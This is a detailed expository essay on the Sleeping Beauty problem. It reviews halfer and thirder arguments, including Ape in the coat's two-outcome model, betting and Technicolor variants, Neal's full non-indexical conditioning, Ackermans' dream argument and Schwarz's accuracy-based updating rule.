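Milano says that Beauty's prior should be conditional. On Sunday she can ask how likely she is to be awake, *supposing* that it is Monday or Tuesday. Milano compares this to packing a sweater for Vienna. You can't yet observe that it is chilly there today, but you can judge how likely it is to be chilly on the day you arrive. The comparison works only when the day is specified, which it isn't for Beauty, and her answer of 3/4 depends on giving the two days equal weight. Ackermans has since tried to fill this gap by letting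 Beauty dream before she wakes. Thirders can therefore satisfy the theorem, but only with a prior that halfers need not accept.

### Two outcomes instead of four

Ape in the coat's own model appeared in March 2024, in *The Solution to Sleeping Beauty*. It has only two outcomes, each with probability 1/2:

- Heads, with a Monday awakening and no other
- Tails, with a Monday awakening and a Tuesday awakening

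Tails-Monday and Tails-Tuesday are thus two names for one outcome. "Monday" now means that a Monday awakening happens in this experiment, which has probability 1, and "Tuesday" means that a Tuesday awakening happens, which has probability 1/2. These events overlap, so their probabilities need not add up to 1. On waking, Beauty learns only that at least one awakening happens, so her credence in Heads stays at 1/2. Learning that a Monday awakening has happened doesn't change it either. If she learned whether the experiment includes a Tuesday awakening, her credence in Heads would become 0 or 1 with equal chance, which again averages to 1/2.

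This lets him be a double halfer without agreeing with Hawley that Beauty should be sure at every waking that it is Monday. In his account, she is sure that a Monday awakening happens, but "today is Monday" has no probability. On Tails, the sentence is true at one waking and false at the next, so it has no fixed truth value for the run, and he doesn't count it as an event.

His reason is that mutually exclusive events, by his definition, can't both happen in the same iteration of the experiment, and the two Tails awakenings do. Milano had anticipated this objection in a footnote. She accepts that the awakenings are not exclusive from a viewpoint outside time, but argues that they are exclusive from Beauty's own viewpoint when she considers the problem, because it can't be both Monday and Tuesday *now*. Ape in the coat finds no justification for adopting that viewpoint, and blames a 1979 paper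 by David Lewis for persuading philosophers that they could replace possible worlds with centred ones without causing mathematical problems.

### The order of the awakenings

To show that the thirder models fit some other experiment, he offers a statistical test, which is to simulate many runs, record the coin and the day at every awakening, and compare the list with lists drawn from each model. Lewis's model fails because Tails-Monday and Tails-Tuesday each make up a quarter of its list instead of a third. Elga's model and the four-cell model get the shares right but the order wrong. In the experiment's list, every Tails-Monday is followed by Tails-Tuesday, but in theirs only a third are.

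The facts about the lists are correct, but the test concerns the order of awakenings, and the thirder's model describes only one awakening. Its three cells give Beauty's credences at that awakening. They imply a random order only if successive awakenings are also assumed to be independent, and no thirder needs that assumption. Similarly, the fact that a *u* nearly always follows a *q* doesn't make a table of English letter frequencies wrong. The table gives the chance of finding each letter at an unspecified place, and predicting the next letter requires a further model.

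Malentropic Gizmo objected that the test takes a third-person view. Ape in the coat replied that the list contains only awakenings that Beauty experiences, and that the drug doesn't make her forget that Tails awakenings come in pairs. That is true, but a thirder Beauty can give each cell 1/3 and still be certain that if this is Tails-Monday, she will wake again tomorrow. She can't see the previous entry in the list, so the order doesn't help her tell which awakening this is.

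Ape in the coat's own model passes because its code adds both Tails entries in one step, which he says essentially repeats the simulation. Another commenter, Signer, asked how an outcome with probability 1/2 could have a frequency of 1/3 in the list. Ape in the coat answered that the list records awakenings rather than outcomes, as if someone tossed a fair coin and wrote every Tails down twice. This defence is fair, but it means that a list of awakenings needn't directly show a model's probabilities, and thirders can use the same point.

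### Two coins

JeffJo proposed a version without a fixed Monday awakening. The experimenters toss two coins and wake Beauty unless both show Heads. They then give her the drug, turn the second coin over, and again wake her unless both show Heads. She states her credence that the first coin shows Heads. As in the original problem, she wakes once if it does and twice if it doesn't.

| Coins as tossed | First round | Second round |
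|---|---|---|
| Heads, Heads | asleep | awake |
| Heads, Tails | awake | asleep |
| Tails, Heads | awake | awake |
| Tails, Tails | awake | awake |

JeffJo argued that in either round the coins are equally likely to be in any of four states, and that being awake rules out one of them, so the answer is 1/3. On this view, the other round shouldn't affect Beauty's credence, because the drug keeps her from connecting it with this one. Ape in the coat replied that she knows how the rounds are related, and that the proper outcomes are the four rows of the table. She wakes in every row, so the answer is 1/2.

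He also granted that if Beauty learned that she was awake in the first round, her credence should be 1/3, because three rows fit the first round and the first coin shows Heads in one of them. The same is true of the second round. His Beauty therefore has a credence of 1/2 and knows that it will fall to 1/3 as soon as anyone tells her which round it is, whichever round that is. This looks just like the predictable change of mind that he objects to in thirders.

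He can escape by denying that "this is the first round" and "this is the second round" form a partition, since on Tails she wakes in both, so the theorem doesn't apply. But if that excuses his Beauty, it is hard to see why a thirder, whose credence at least stays at 1/3 after the news, can't also appeal to a change in what "now" refers to.

### Copies and branches

Wei Dai had come to doubt probabilities for one's own position for similar reasons, but wondered how widely Ape in the coat's rule applied. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of the universe. If Beauty's coin is a quantum one, Heads and Tails both happen, so the rule would give both probability 1. Ape in the coat answered that we can ask what happens in *this* branch, as if someone had picked it at random. Wei Dai then supposed that the experimenters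 prevent anything Beauty does at one awakening from affecting the other, and asked why she could not ask about *this* awakening in the same way. Ape in the coat replied that the awakenings would still depend on each other, because the second always follows the first, whereas branches exclude each other.

Signer pressed him on copying. Suppose that on Tails the experimenters split Beauty into two people, who wake in separate rooms. Both awakenings happen in the same run, so by his definition they shouldn't be exclusive either. Yet he allows each person to have a credence about her room, because the copies are different people with no causal connection. A big meal on Monday may send Beauty to the toilet on Tuesday, but a meal in Room 1 doesn't affect the person in Room 2.

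The difference is real, but he started with a different one. He defined exclusive events only in terms of the run of the experiment, and the axioms of probability don't involve causes or personal identity. If his argument depends on a claim about who counts as the same person, then it is a philosophical argument for his sample space, not a mathematical proof that thirders have broken the rules of probability.

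### "Today is Monday"

Several readers found it hardest to accept that Beauty has no credence about the day. Markvy suggested that she could make a sensible guess if a friend with a stopped watch phoned to ask whether it was Monday or Tuesday and offered her $100 for a correct answer. Ape in the coat replied that a call might distinguish one awakening from the other and so change the experiment. If someone asked at every awakening, she could still choose how to act by combining the probabilities of a Monday awakening, which is 1, and a Tuesday awakening, which is 1/2. Their ratio is 2 to 1, the same as that of the thirder's credences of 2/3 and 1/3.

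Markvy insisted that at the moment Beauty asks aloud what day it is, the question has an answer, and an experimenter who overhears her knows it. Ape in the coat agreed that the question is well formed for the experimenter, but said that for Beauty there is no single such moment, because on Tails she asks twice. He also accepted that she shouldn't be surprised to hear "Monday", even if she already knew the coin had landed Tails. He compared her to someone who knows that a room will contain a red ball however a coin lands, and a blue one as well if it lands Tails, and who isn't surprised to find the red one. But on Tails that person can see both balls at once, while Beauty will hear only one day named and can't be certain in advance which it will be.

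Markvy eventually found the position consistent but "very disorienting". One oddity was that "today is Monday" has no probability on its own but can have one if we suppose that a tornado is hitting the laboratory, because a rare event would single out a day.

In *Semantic Disagreement of Sleeping Beauty Problem* (May 2024), Ape in the coat calls the thirder's 1/3 a "weighted probability". In his example, you get a blue ball if a coin lands Heads, or a blue ball followed by a red one if it lands Tails. The probability of getting a blue ball is 1, and the probability of getting a red ball is 1/2. Dividing both by their sum, 3/2, gives weighted probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Beauty's weighted probability of Heads on waking is 1/3, and her ordinary probability is 1/2. He says that each of these statements implies the other, so the remaining disagreement is about words.

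Weighted probabilities follow their own rule, "Conservation of Expected Evidence and Weight". They may change when new evidence arrives or when the number of things that can happen in one run changes, so Beauty's can go from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 during the experiment and back to 1/2 on Wednesday. Once she is awake, they also satisfy ordinary conservation of expected evidence if someone tells her the day. Ape in the coat had called the shift from 1/2 to 1/3 an obvious violation. He now allows it for weighted probabilities, but still denies that a weighted probability is the credence a rational person should have.

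JBlack, commenting on that post, saw no need for a new kind of probability. JBlack's sample space consists of the possible situations in which someone asks Beauty for her credence, each labelled with a day and a result of the toss. Each situation falls on only one day, so the labels are mutually exclusive and the usual axioms apply. Ape in the coat agreed that this is a valid probability space for some experiment, but not for this one, in which a single run can contain two of the situations. JBlack is right about the mathematics, since the axioms allow a trial to be either a run or an occasion of being asked. JBlack also raised a version without a coin, in which Beauty always wakes on both days and can't tell them apart. Ape in the coat accepted that even there she can't assign a credence to its being Monday, although most people in her place would say the chances were even.

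## Bets, coloured rooms and dreams: further tests from 2024 to 2026

Some thirders point to betting as proof that they are right. If Beauty can bet on the coin every time she wakes, she should use odds that match a credence of 1/3. Ape in the coat's *Beauty and the Bets* (2024) shows that his own model leads to the same odds.

Suppose every bet counts. A thirder gives Heads 1/3 and Tails 2/3, so she will bet on Heads only if she stands to win at least twice what she risks, which is odds of 1:2. Ape in the coat gives each side 1/2 but reaches the same odds, pointing out that on Tails Beauty makes and loses the bet twice. Now suppose only one bet counts per experiment, however often she agrees to it. His odds become 1:1. The thirder's credence in Tails is still 2/3, but only one of the two Tails awakenings can now cost her money, so her odds are also 1:1.

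Expected gain is probability multiplied by payoff. Thirders account for the extra awakening in the probability, while Ape in the coat accounts for it in the payoff. He concludes that giving the right odds is necessary for a model to be correct, but not sufficient.

Lewisian halfers do worse. A commenter on *The Closed Eyes Argument For Thirding*, a LessWrong post from April 2024, worked through a bet that people often cite in favour of halfers. Beauty names a side each time she wakes. On Wednesday she gains $1 if she was right and loses $1 if she was wrong, but the bet is void if her answers differed. Suppose she plans to name Heads with probability q each time. On Sunday, every value of q has an expected gain of zero. When a thirder wakes, she values both answers at 1/3 − 2q/3, so she is still indifferent. A Lewisian halfer values Heads at 1/2 − q/2 and Tails at −q/2, so she prefers Heads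 by 50 cents, whatever she planned. Ape in the coat agrees that Lewis's model is a bad guide to betting.

### A bet made on Sunday

Ape in the coat objects to how thirders value bets they made before the experiment. Suppose Beauty bets $10 on Heads at even odds on Sunday, and the experimenters settle the bet on Wednesday. When she wakes with a credence of 1/3, the bet seems to be worth (1/3 × $10) − (2/3 × $10) = −$3.33, so she might pay $1 to cancel it. But the bet was fair, so if she always cancels, she loses $1 per experiment. To avoid this, she has to count the $10 she could lose on Tails as $5 at each awakening. He objects that this changes the value of a bet she has already made.

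A commenter replied that thirders would regret the Sunday bet only if someone had hidden its terms from them. It matters whether the money depends on tosses or on awakenings, and Beauty can allow for that at any time. This is a good reply, because the $10 is worth the same to her throughout, but on Tails she gets two chances to cancel a single bet, so she shouldn't count the full saving for each chance. Ape in the coat can still say that his bookkeeping is simpler, but that doesn't make her credence wrong.

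The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz found a way to make a thirder lose money for certain. Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, offers Beauty two deals:

- On Sunday, she gains $8 on Heads and loses $7 on Tails.
- When she wakes, she loses $9 on Heads and gains $6 on Tails.

The first is worth 50 cents to someone with a credence of 1/2 in Heads, and the second is worth $1 to someone with a credence of 1/3. If she takes both, she loses $1 however the coin lands. If the experimenters offered the second deal only on Monday, she would know what day it was, so Schwarz has them offer it at every awakening. On Tails, it takes effect only if she accepts both times, and it pays only once. A thirder should then accept if she is at least 3/4 confident that, on Tails, she also accepts at the other awakening.

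She can avoid the loss if she expects to refuse at the other awakening, because refusing is then the better choice at this one too. Schwarz also concedes that others have found similar traps for halfers, so the trap is no reason to prefer 1/2.

### Red rooms and blue rooms

The philosopher Michael Titelbaum devised a version called Technicolor Beauty, in which the room is red on one day and blue on the other, in random order. Ape in the coat adds a bet on Tails that risks $3 to win $2. The bet counts once per experiment, and Beauty needs to accept it only once.

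If she always accepts, her expected gain is (1/2 × 2) − (1/2 × 3) = −$0.50. If she accepts only in a red room, it is (1/2 × 2) − (1/4 × 3) = +$0.25. On Tails, she is sure to see red on one of the two days, but on Heads she has only a 50% chance of seeing it, which halves her expected loss.

She could get a smaller benefit in an ordinary room by deciding at random. If she accepts with probability p at each awakening, her expected gain is p/2 − p², which peaks at about 6 cents when p = 1/4. Using the colours works better because she then accepts exactly once on Tails.

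Ape in the coat says that thirders miss this strategy. Since they think the colour has nothing to do with the coin, he expects them to treat the case like the original and refuse the bet. But a thirder can find the strategy as well. In a red room her credence in Tails is 2/3, as it is at every awakening. If she bets only in red rooms, she never places the bet twice, so she has nothing to discount:

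(2/3 × 2) − (1/3 × 3) = 1/3

She wakes in a red room an average of 0.75 times per experiment and gains an average of 33 cents each time, so she makes 25 cents per experiment, as he calculated. For her, the colour is useful because it limits how often she bets, even though it tells her nothing about the coin.

A commenter had already said that thirders could adapt in this way. Ape in the coat answered that thirders' probabilities give no indication of the strategy, whereas his own model does, because in it the colour changes Beauty's credence. The probability that the room is red at some point in the experiment is 1/2 on Heads and 1 on Tails. Learning that this has happened lowers her credence in Heads to (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3.

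But the same calculation works for blue, and Beauty always sees one colour or the other, so she would know on Sunday that her credence in Heads was going to fall to 1/3. Conservation of expected evidence doesn't forbid this, because she sees both colours on Tails, so seeing red and seeing blue don't form a partition. A proper partition would be "only red", "only blue" and "both", with probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Heads is certain given either of the first two and impossible given the third, so the weighted average is 1/2. Even so, a halfer whose credence drops to 1/3 whichever colour she sees is effectively a thirder.

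Ape in the coat avoids this by having Beauty choose a colour in advance. If she has chosen red and sees red, she has observed "red". If she sees blue instead, or never chose a colour, she has only observed "red or blue", which was certain all along, so her credence stays at 1/2. He justifies this with betting results. Someone who bets on Tails only in red rooms, or only in blue rooms, wins two thirds of her bets, but someone who bets in rooms of both colours wins only half.

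This explains why she should pick one colour to bet on, but it is much less clear why her pick should affect what she learns when she looks at the walls. One commenter, a halfer and psychologist, doubted that choosing red would stop anyone from noticing that a room was blue. Ape in the coat's replies also conflict. He said that a Beauty who has chosen red and sees blue should lower her probability that the room is red at some point in the experiment from 3/4 to 1/2. That is right if Heads stays at 1/2, but she can't reach 1/2 by learning only "red or blue", because learning what she was already certain of doesn't change her probabilities.

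Choosing a colour doesn't make Beauty's credences balance, either. If she chose red, her credence in Heads is 1/3 when she sees red and 1/2 when she sees blue, so it averages less than 1/2. Learning that the room is *never* red would restore the balance, since this has a probability of 1/4 and makes Heads certain, but she can't learn it while the experiment is running. The thirder's four-cell model has the same numbers, and its balancing case is a Tuesday that Beauty sleeps through. Ape in the coat can reply that his Beauty doesn't change her mind in every run, since a quarter of runs contain no red room. But he can no longer object to thirders merely because Beauty can't observe what would balance her credences.

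### Rare events and full memories

Technicolor Beauty began as an argument for thirders. As *Beauty and the Bets* reports, Briggs argued in *Putting a Value on Beauty* that the colour of the room "tells Beauty nothing about the outcome of the coin toss", yet a halfer who takes it into account ends up at 1/3. A thirder's credence is 1/3 whether or not the room is coloured. Ape in the coat says Briggs assumes the thirder's view, since the colour is irrelevant only if 1/3 was already the right answer.

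The argument also applies to ordinary rooms, because no two mornings are exactly alike. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, proposes conditioning on everything one remembers and perceives. "Non-indexical" means leaving out the fact that these memories are one's own, so the evidence is only that someone with exactly these memories exists.

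Let p be the chance that a given awakening includes some exact set of details, such as a fly in one corner and a passing thought about lunch. If the two days are independent, the chance that these details occur at least once is p on Heads and 2p − p² on Tails, so

P(Heads | details occur) = p/(3p − p²) = 1/(3 − p)

This is almost exactly 1/3 when the details are very unlikely. It rises to 2/5 when p is 1/2 and returns to 1/2 when p is 1 and every awakening is sure to be the same.

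Ape in the coat uses the same formula but applies it only to events that Beauty specified in advance. Suppose she tosses a coin eight times whenever she wakes. If she named a sequence beforehand and now sees it, p is 1/256 and her credence in Heads should fall to 256/767, or about 0.334. If she named nothing, the sequence she sees also had a 1/256 chance, but he says she has observed only "some sequence or other", which has a probability of 1, so her credence stays at 1/2.

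This distinction is useful against people who are amazed by coincidences after the fact. But Bayesians normally condition on the exact result, whether or not anyone predicted it. As Neal points out, conditioning on extra information is always safe, because irrelevant information won't change the answer. Ape in the coat therefore needs a reason for Beauty to discard the details she can see.

A commenter gave Ape in the coat an example from the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, though it also counts against Ape in the coat's own rule. Beauty wakes on both days and sees a different coin each day. Before she looks, her credence that the two coins match is 1/2. If she sees tails and treats this as "at least one coin shows tails", her credence falls to 1/3. The same reasoning would lower it to 1/3 if she saw heads, so it would fall whichever side she saw. The commenter concluded that seeing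 something today isn't the same as learning that it happens at least once. Ape in the coat accepted 1/3 if she had chosen tails in advance, and kept 1/2 if she hadn't.

Neal's rule gives 1/2 here without any advance choice. Suppose Beauty sees tails along with many other details that are unlikely to recur. If both coins show tails, she has two chances to have exactly this experience, and if only one does, she has one chance. Two tails has a prior probability of 1/4, and exactly one tails has 1/2, so the two possibilities become equally likely. The trouble came from reducing her evidence to "tails at least once". Neal warns against the same mistake in an example about volunteers who each toss a coin three times. This makes his rule more plausible, but it doesn't show that a halfer must accept it. Someone who always conditions this way will predictably move from 1/2 on Sunday to about 1/3 on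 waking, the change Ape in the coat objects to.

### Closed eyes and dreams

Other arguments give Beauty a chance to think before she finds out whether she is in a waking that counts. *The Closed Eyes Argument For Thirding* changes what happens on Tuesday after Heads. Instead of letting Beauty sleep, the experimenters erase her memory of Monday, take her home, and let her wake in her own bed. On Tails, she wakes in the laboratory on both days. The argument then runs as follows:

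1. If she is in the laboratory, her credence in Heads should be the same as in the original problem, since all that differs is what happens elsewhere after Heads.
2. Before she opens her eyes, she knows that she wakes twice however the coin lands. Her credence in Heads is 1/2.
3. She opens her eyes and sees the laboratory. The chance of this was 1/2 on Heads and 1 on Tails, so her credence falls to 1/3.
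4. It can't matter whether she stopped to think with her eyes closed, so the answer is 1/3 in the original problem too.

Here Beauty can observe the missing quarter of cases, in which she wakes at home and knows the coin landed Heads. Including these cases brings her average credence in Heads back to 1/2.

A double halfer who follows Ape in the coat can reject step 3. In his model, a Beauty who sees the laboratory learns only that she wakes there *at some point*, which was certain either way. Her credence in Heads therefore stays at 1/2, but it rises to 1 if she sees her own bedroom. So while her eyes are closed, she knows that opening them may make her more confident of Heads but can't make her less so. He would say that "laboratory at some point" and "home at some point" both happen if the coin lands Heads, so they aren't a partition. He used this defence for Monday and Tuesday in a comment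 on the post. It is consistent, but it implies that seeing a laboratory she might not have seen gives her no evidence about the coin.

Ackermans replaces closed eyes with a dream. The first version of his argument, Ackermans (2024), in *Sleeping Beauty*, was meant to refute every kind of halfer. In the 2026 version, his target is Lewisian halfers. Beauty has a lucid dream early on both Monday and Tuesday, and she can reason while she dreams. She knows that it is one of those two days but not which. Nothing in the dream bears on the coin, so her credence in Heads is still 1/2. She also gives some credence to Heads-Tuesday, so her credence in Heads-Monday, x, must be less than 1/2. When the experimenters wake her, she rules out Heads-Tuesday, and her credence in Heads becomes

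x/(x + 1/2)

This is less than 1/2 for any x below 1/2. If the two days are equally likely and independent of the coin, x is 1/4 and the answer is 1/3.

One objection is that Beauty can learn that she has been woken, but can't learn that she hasn't, so her possible evidence isn't a partition. Ackermans replies with a case in which you know that it is June but not which day. Someone tosses a coin, and if it lands Heads you will die in five seconds unless it is 1 June. If you survive, you should be nearly sure of Tails, with a credence in Heads of (1/60)/(1/60 + 1/2) = 1/31, even though you could never have observed your own death. This answers a Lewisian halfer, but Ape in the coat can reply as he could to the plane crash, since you die in most runs where the coin lands Heads.

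Lewisians can also object that the original Beauty doesn't dream. Ackermans answers that remembering a dream gives her no evidence about the coin, and that a Beauty who didn't dream could still work out what she would have believed if she had. If the dreamer's credences are better, she should adopt them.

None of this applies to a double halfer who denies that "today is Tuesday" has a probability. In the two-outcome model, the dreamer has no credence in Heads-Tuesday to rule out, and she was always going to be woken at some point. Ackermans says that his argument doesn't refute double halfers. But Titelbaum raised another problem for them, in which the experimenters toss a second coin on Tuesday that has no effect on Beauty. Suppose a double halfer gives Heads-Monday 1/2 and each Tails awakening 1/4. Her credence that *today's* toss lands heads is then 1/2 + (1/4 × 1/2) = 5/8, although both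 coins are fair. A thirder gets 1/3 + (1/3 × 1/2) = 1/2. Ackermans (2025) argues that double halfers must match their credence to the known chance for Monday's toss but not for today's, and that this undermines their main reason for holding the position.

Ape in the coat could answer this by using a separate probability model for today's toss. When a commenter asked about betting on the colour of today's room, he allowed a separate model for questions whose answer has the same probability on every day. Both tosses are fair, so he could give today's toss a probability of 1/2 on the same grounds. But he would then need one model for today's toss and another for Monday's, although on Monday they are the same toss.

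### The best update and the best-supported belief

Schwarz thinks that halfers and thirders are answering different questions. One is what Beauty's evidence supports when she wakes, and he agrees with thirders that the answer is 1/3. The other is how she should revise the beliefs she held on Sunday, given that she may lose her memory, and he thinks the answer to that is 1/2.

He imagines Beauty choosing on Sunday how she will update, with the aim of making her later beliefs as accurate as possible. Whatever credence she chooses will occur once on Heads and twice on Tails. Let x be her waking credence in Heads, and measure its error by the square of its distance from the truth, which is 1 on Heads and 0 on Tails. If she averages the errors at the two Tails awakenings, she should minimise

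½(1 − x)² + ½x²

which gives x = 1/2. If she adds them together, the second term doubles to x², and the best choice is x = 1/3. This is the choice between per-experiment and per-awakening counting again, this time with errors in place of bets.

Schwarz prefers the average rule because of what the total rule implies about copying. Fred goes to sleep knowing that a machine will recreate him on one moon if a coin lands Heads and on two moons if it lands Tails. Under the total rule, he should wake with a credence of 2/3 in Tails, although he has learned nothing unexpected. By the same reasoning, someone unsure whether the universe keeps splitting should grow more confident each day that it does. Schwarz finds this implausible and adds that it violates Reflection. A thirder who accepts 1/3 for Heads in the incubator case will probably accept it for Fred too.

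Schwarz also uses the averaging rule to answer arguments from similar cases. In the closed-eyes experiment, Beauty's first waking belief occurs twice however the coin lands, so averaging gives the thirder's answer there and 1/2 in the original. He applies the same reasoning to an older case in which Beauty always wakes twice and a signal on Tuesday distinguishes the two results. The rule also gives 1/2 in Technicolor Beauty, whichever colour she sees. But it doesn't support double halfers, since it implies that her credence in Heads should rise to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday.

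In the blog post *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, Schwarz says the answer depends on whether earlier beliefs constrain later ones. He thinks halfing is the most plausible view if they do, and thirding is the most plausible if only present evidence matters. This partly fits Ape in the coat's objection, because conservation of expected evidence also connects earlier beliefs to later ones. But Schwarz gets 1/2 from a rule for coping with memory loss, and he does not claim that thirders have made a mathematical mistake.

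Ackermans replies that Schwarz has changed the experiment. In Schwarz's version, Beauty loses her memory of Monday only if the coin lands Tails, while in Lewis's and Elga's versions the experimenters erase it either way. The difference matters because the averaging rule includes every later moment at which Beauty updates directly from her Sunday beliefs. If she has forgotten her wakings by Wednesday, the rule also gives weight to Wednesday.

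| Version | When she forgets | Credence in Heads under Schwarz's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Schwarz | Monday night, only on Tails | 1/2 |
| Lewis | Monday night, however the coin lands | 1/3 |
| Elga | After every waking | 3/7 |

It is hard to see why Beauty's credence on Monday should depend on what she will remember on Wednesday. In a more extreme case from Ackermans, Beauty wakes on a million days if the coin lands Tails, forgets each one, and learns the date immediately on all but the first two. The rule then divides the one-half credence in Tails among a million wakings, so on Monday she should be 99.9998% sure of Heads.

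He repairs the rule by averaging only over moments that Beauty can't tell apart, which restores 1/2 in all of these versions. But the repaired rule gives 1/3 if she dreams first. It also stops giving 1/2 if she cares equally about her accuracy after hearing that it is Monday. In that case, Ackermans uses squared error to calculate a best waking credence of about 0.42. He also questions why Beauty should average at all. On Sunday she expects each Tails awakening to be as likely as the Heads one and to last as long, so he sees no reason for her to give errors at the Tails awakenings only half the weight. If she gives them full weight, the answer is 1/3.
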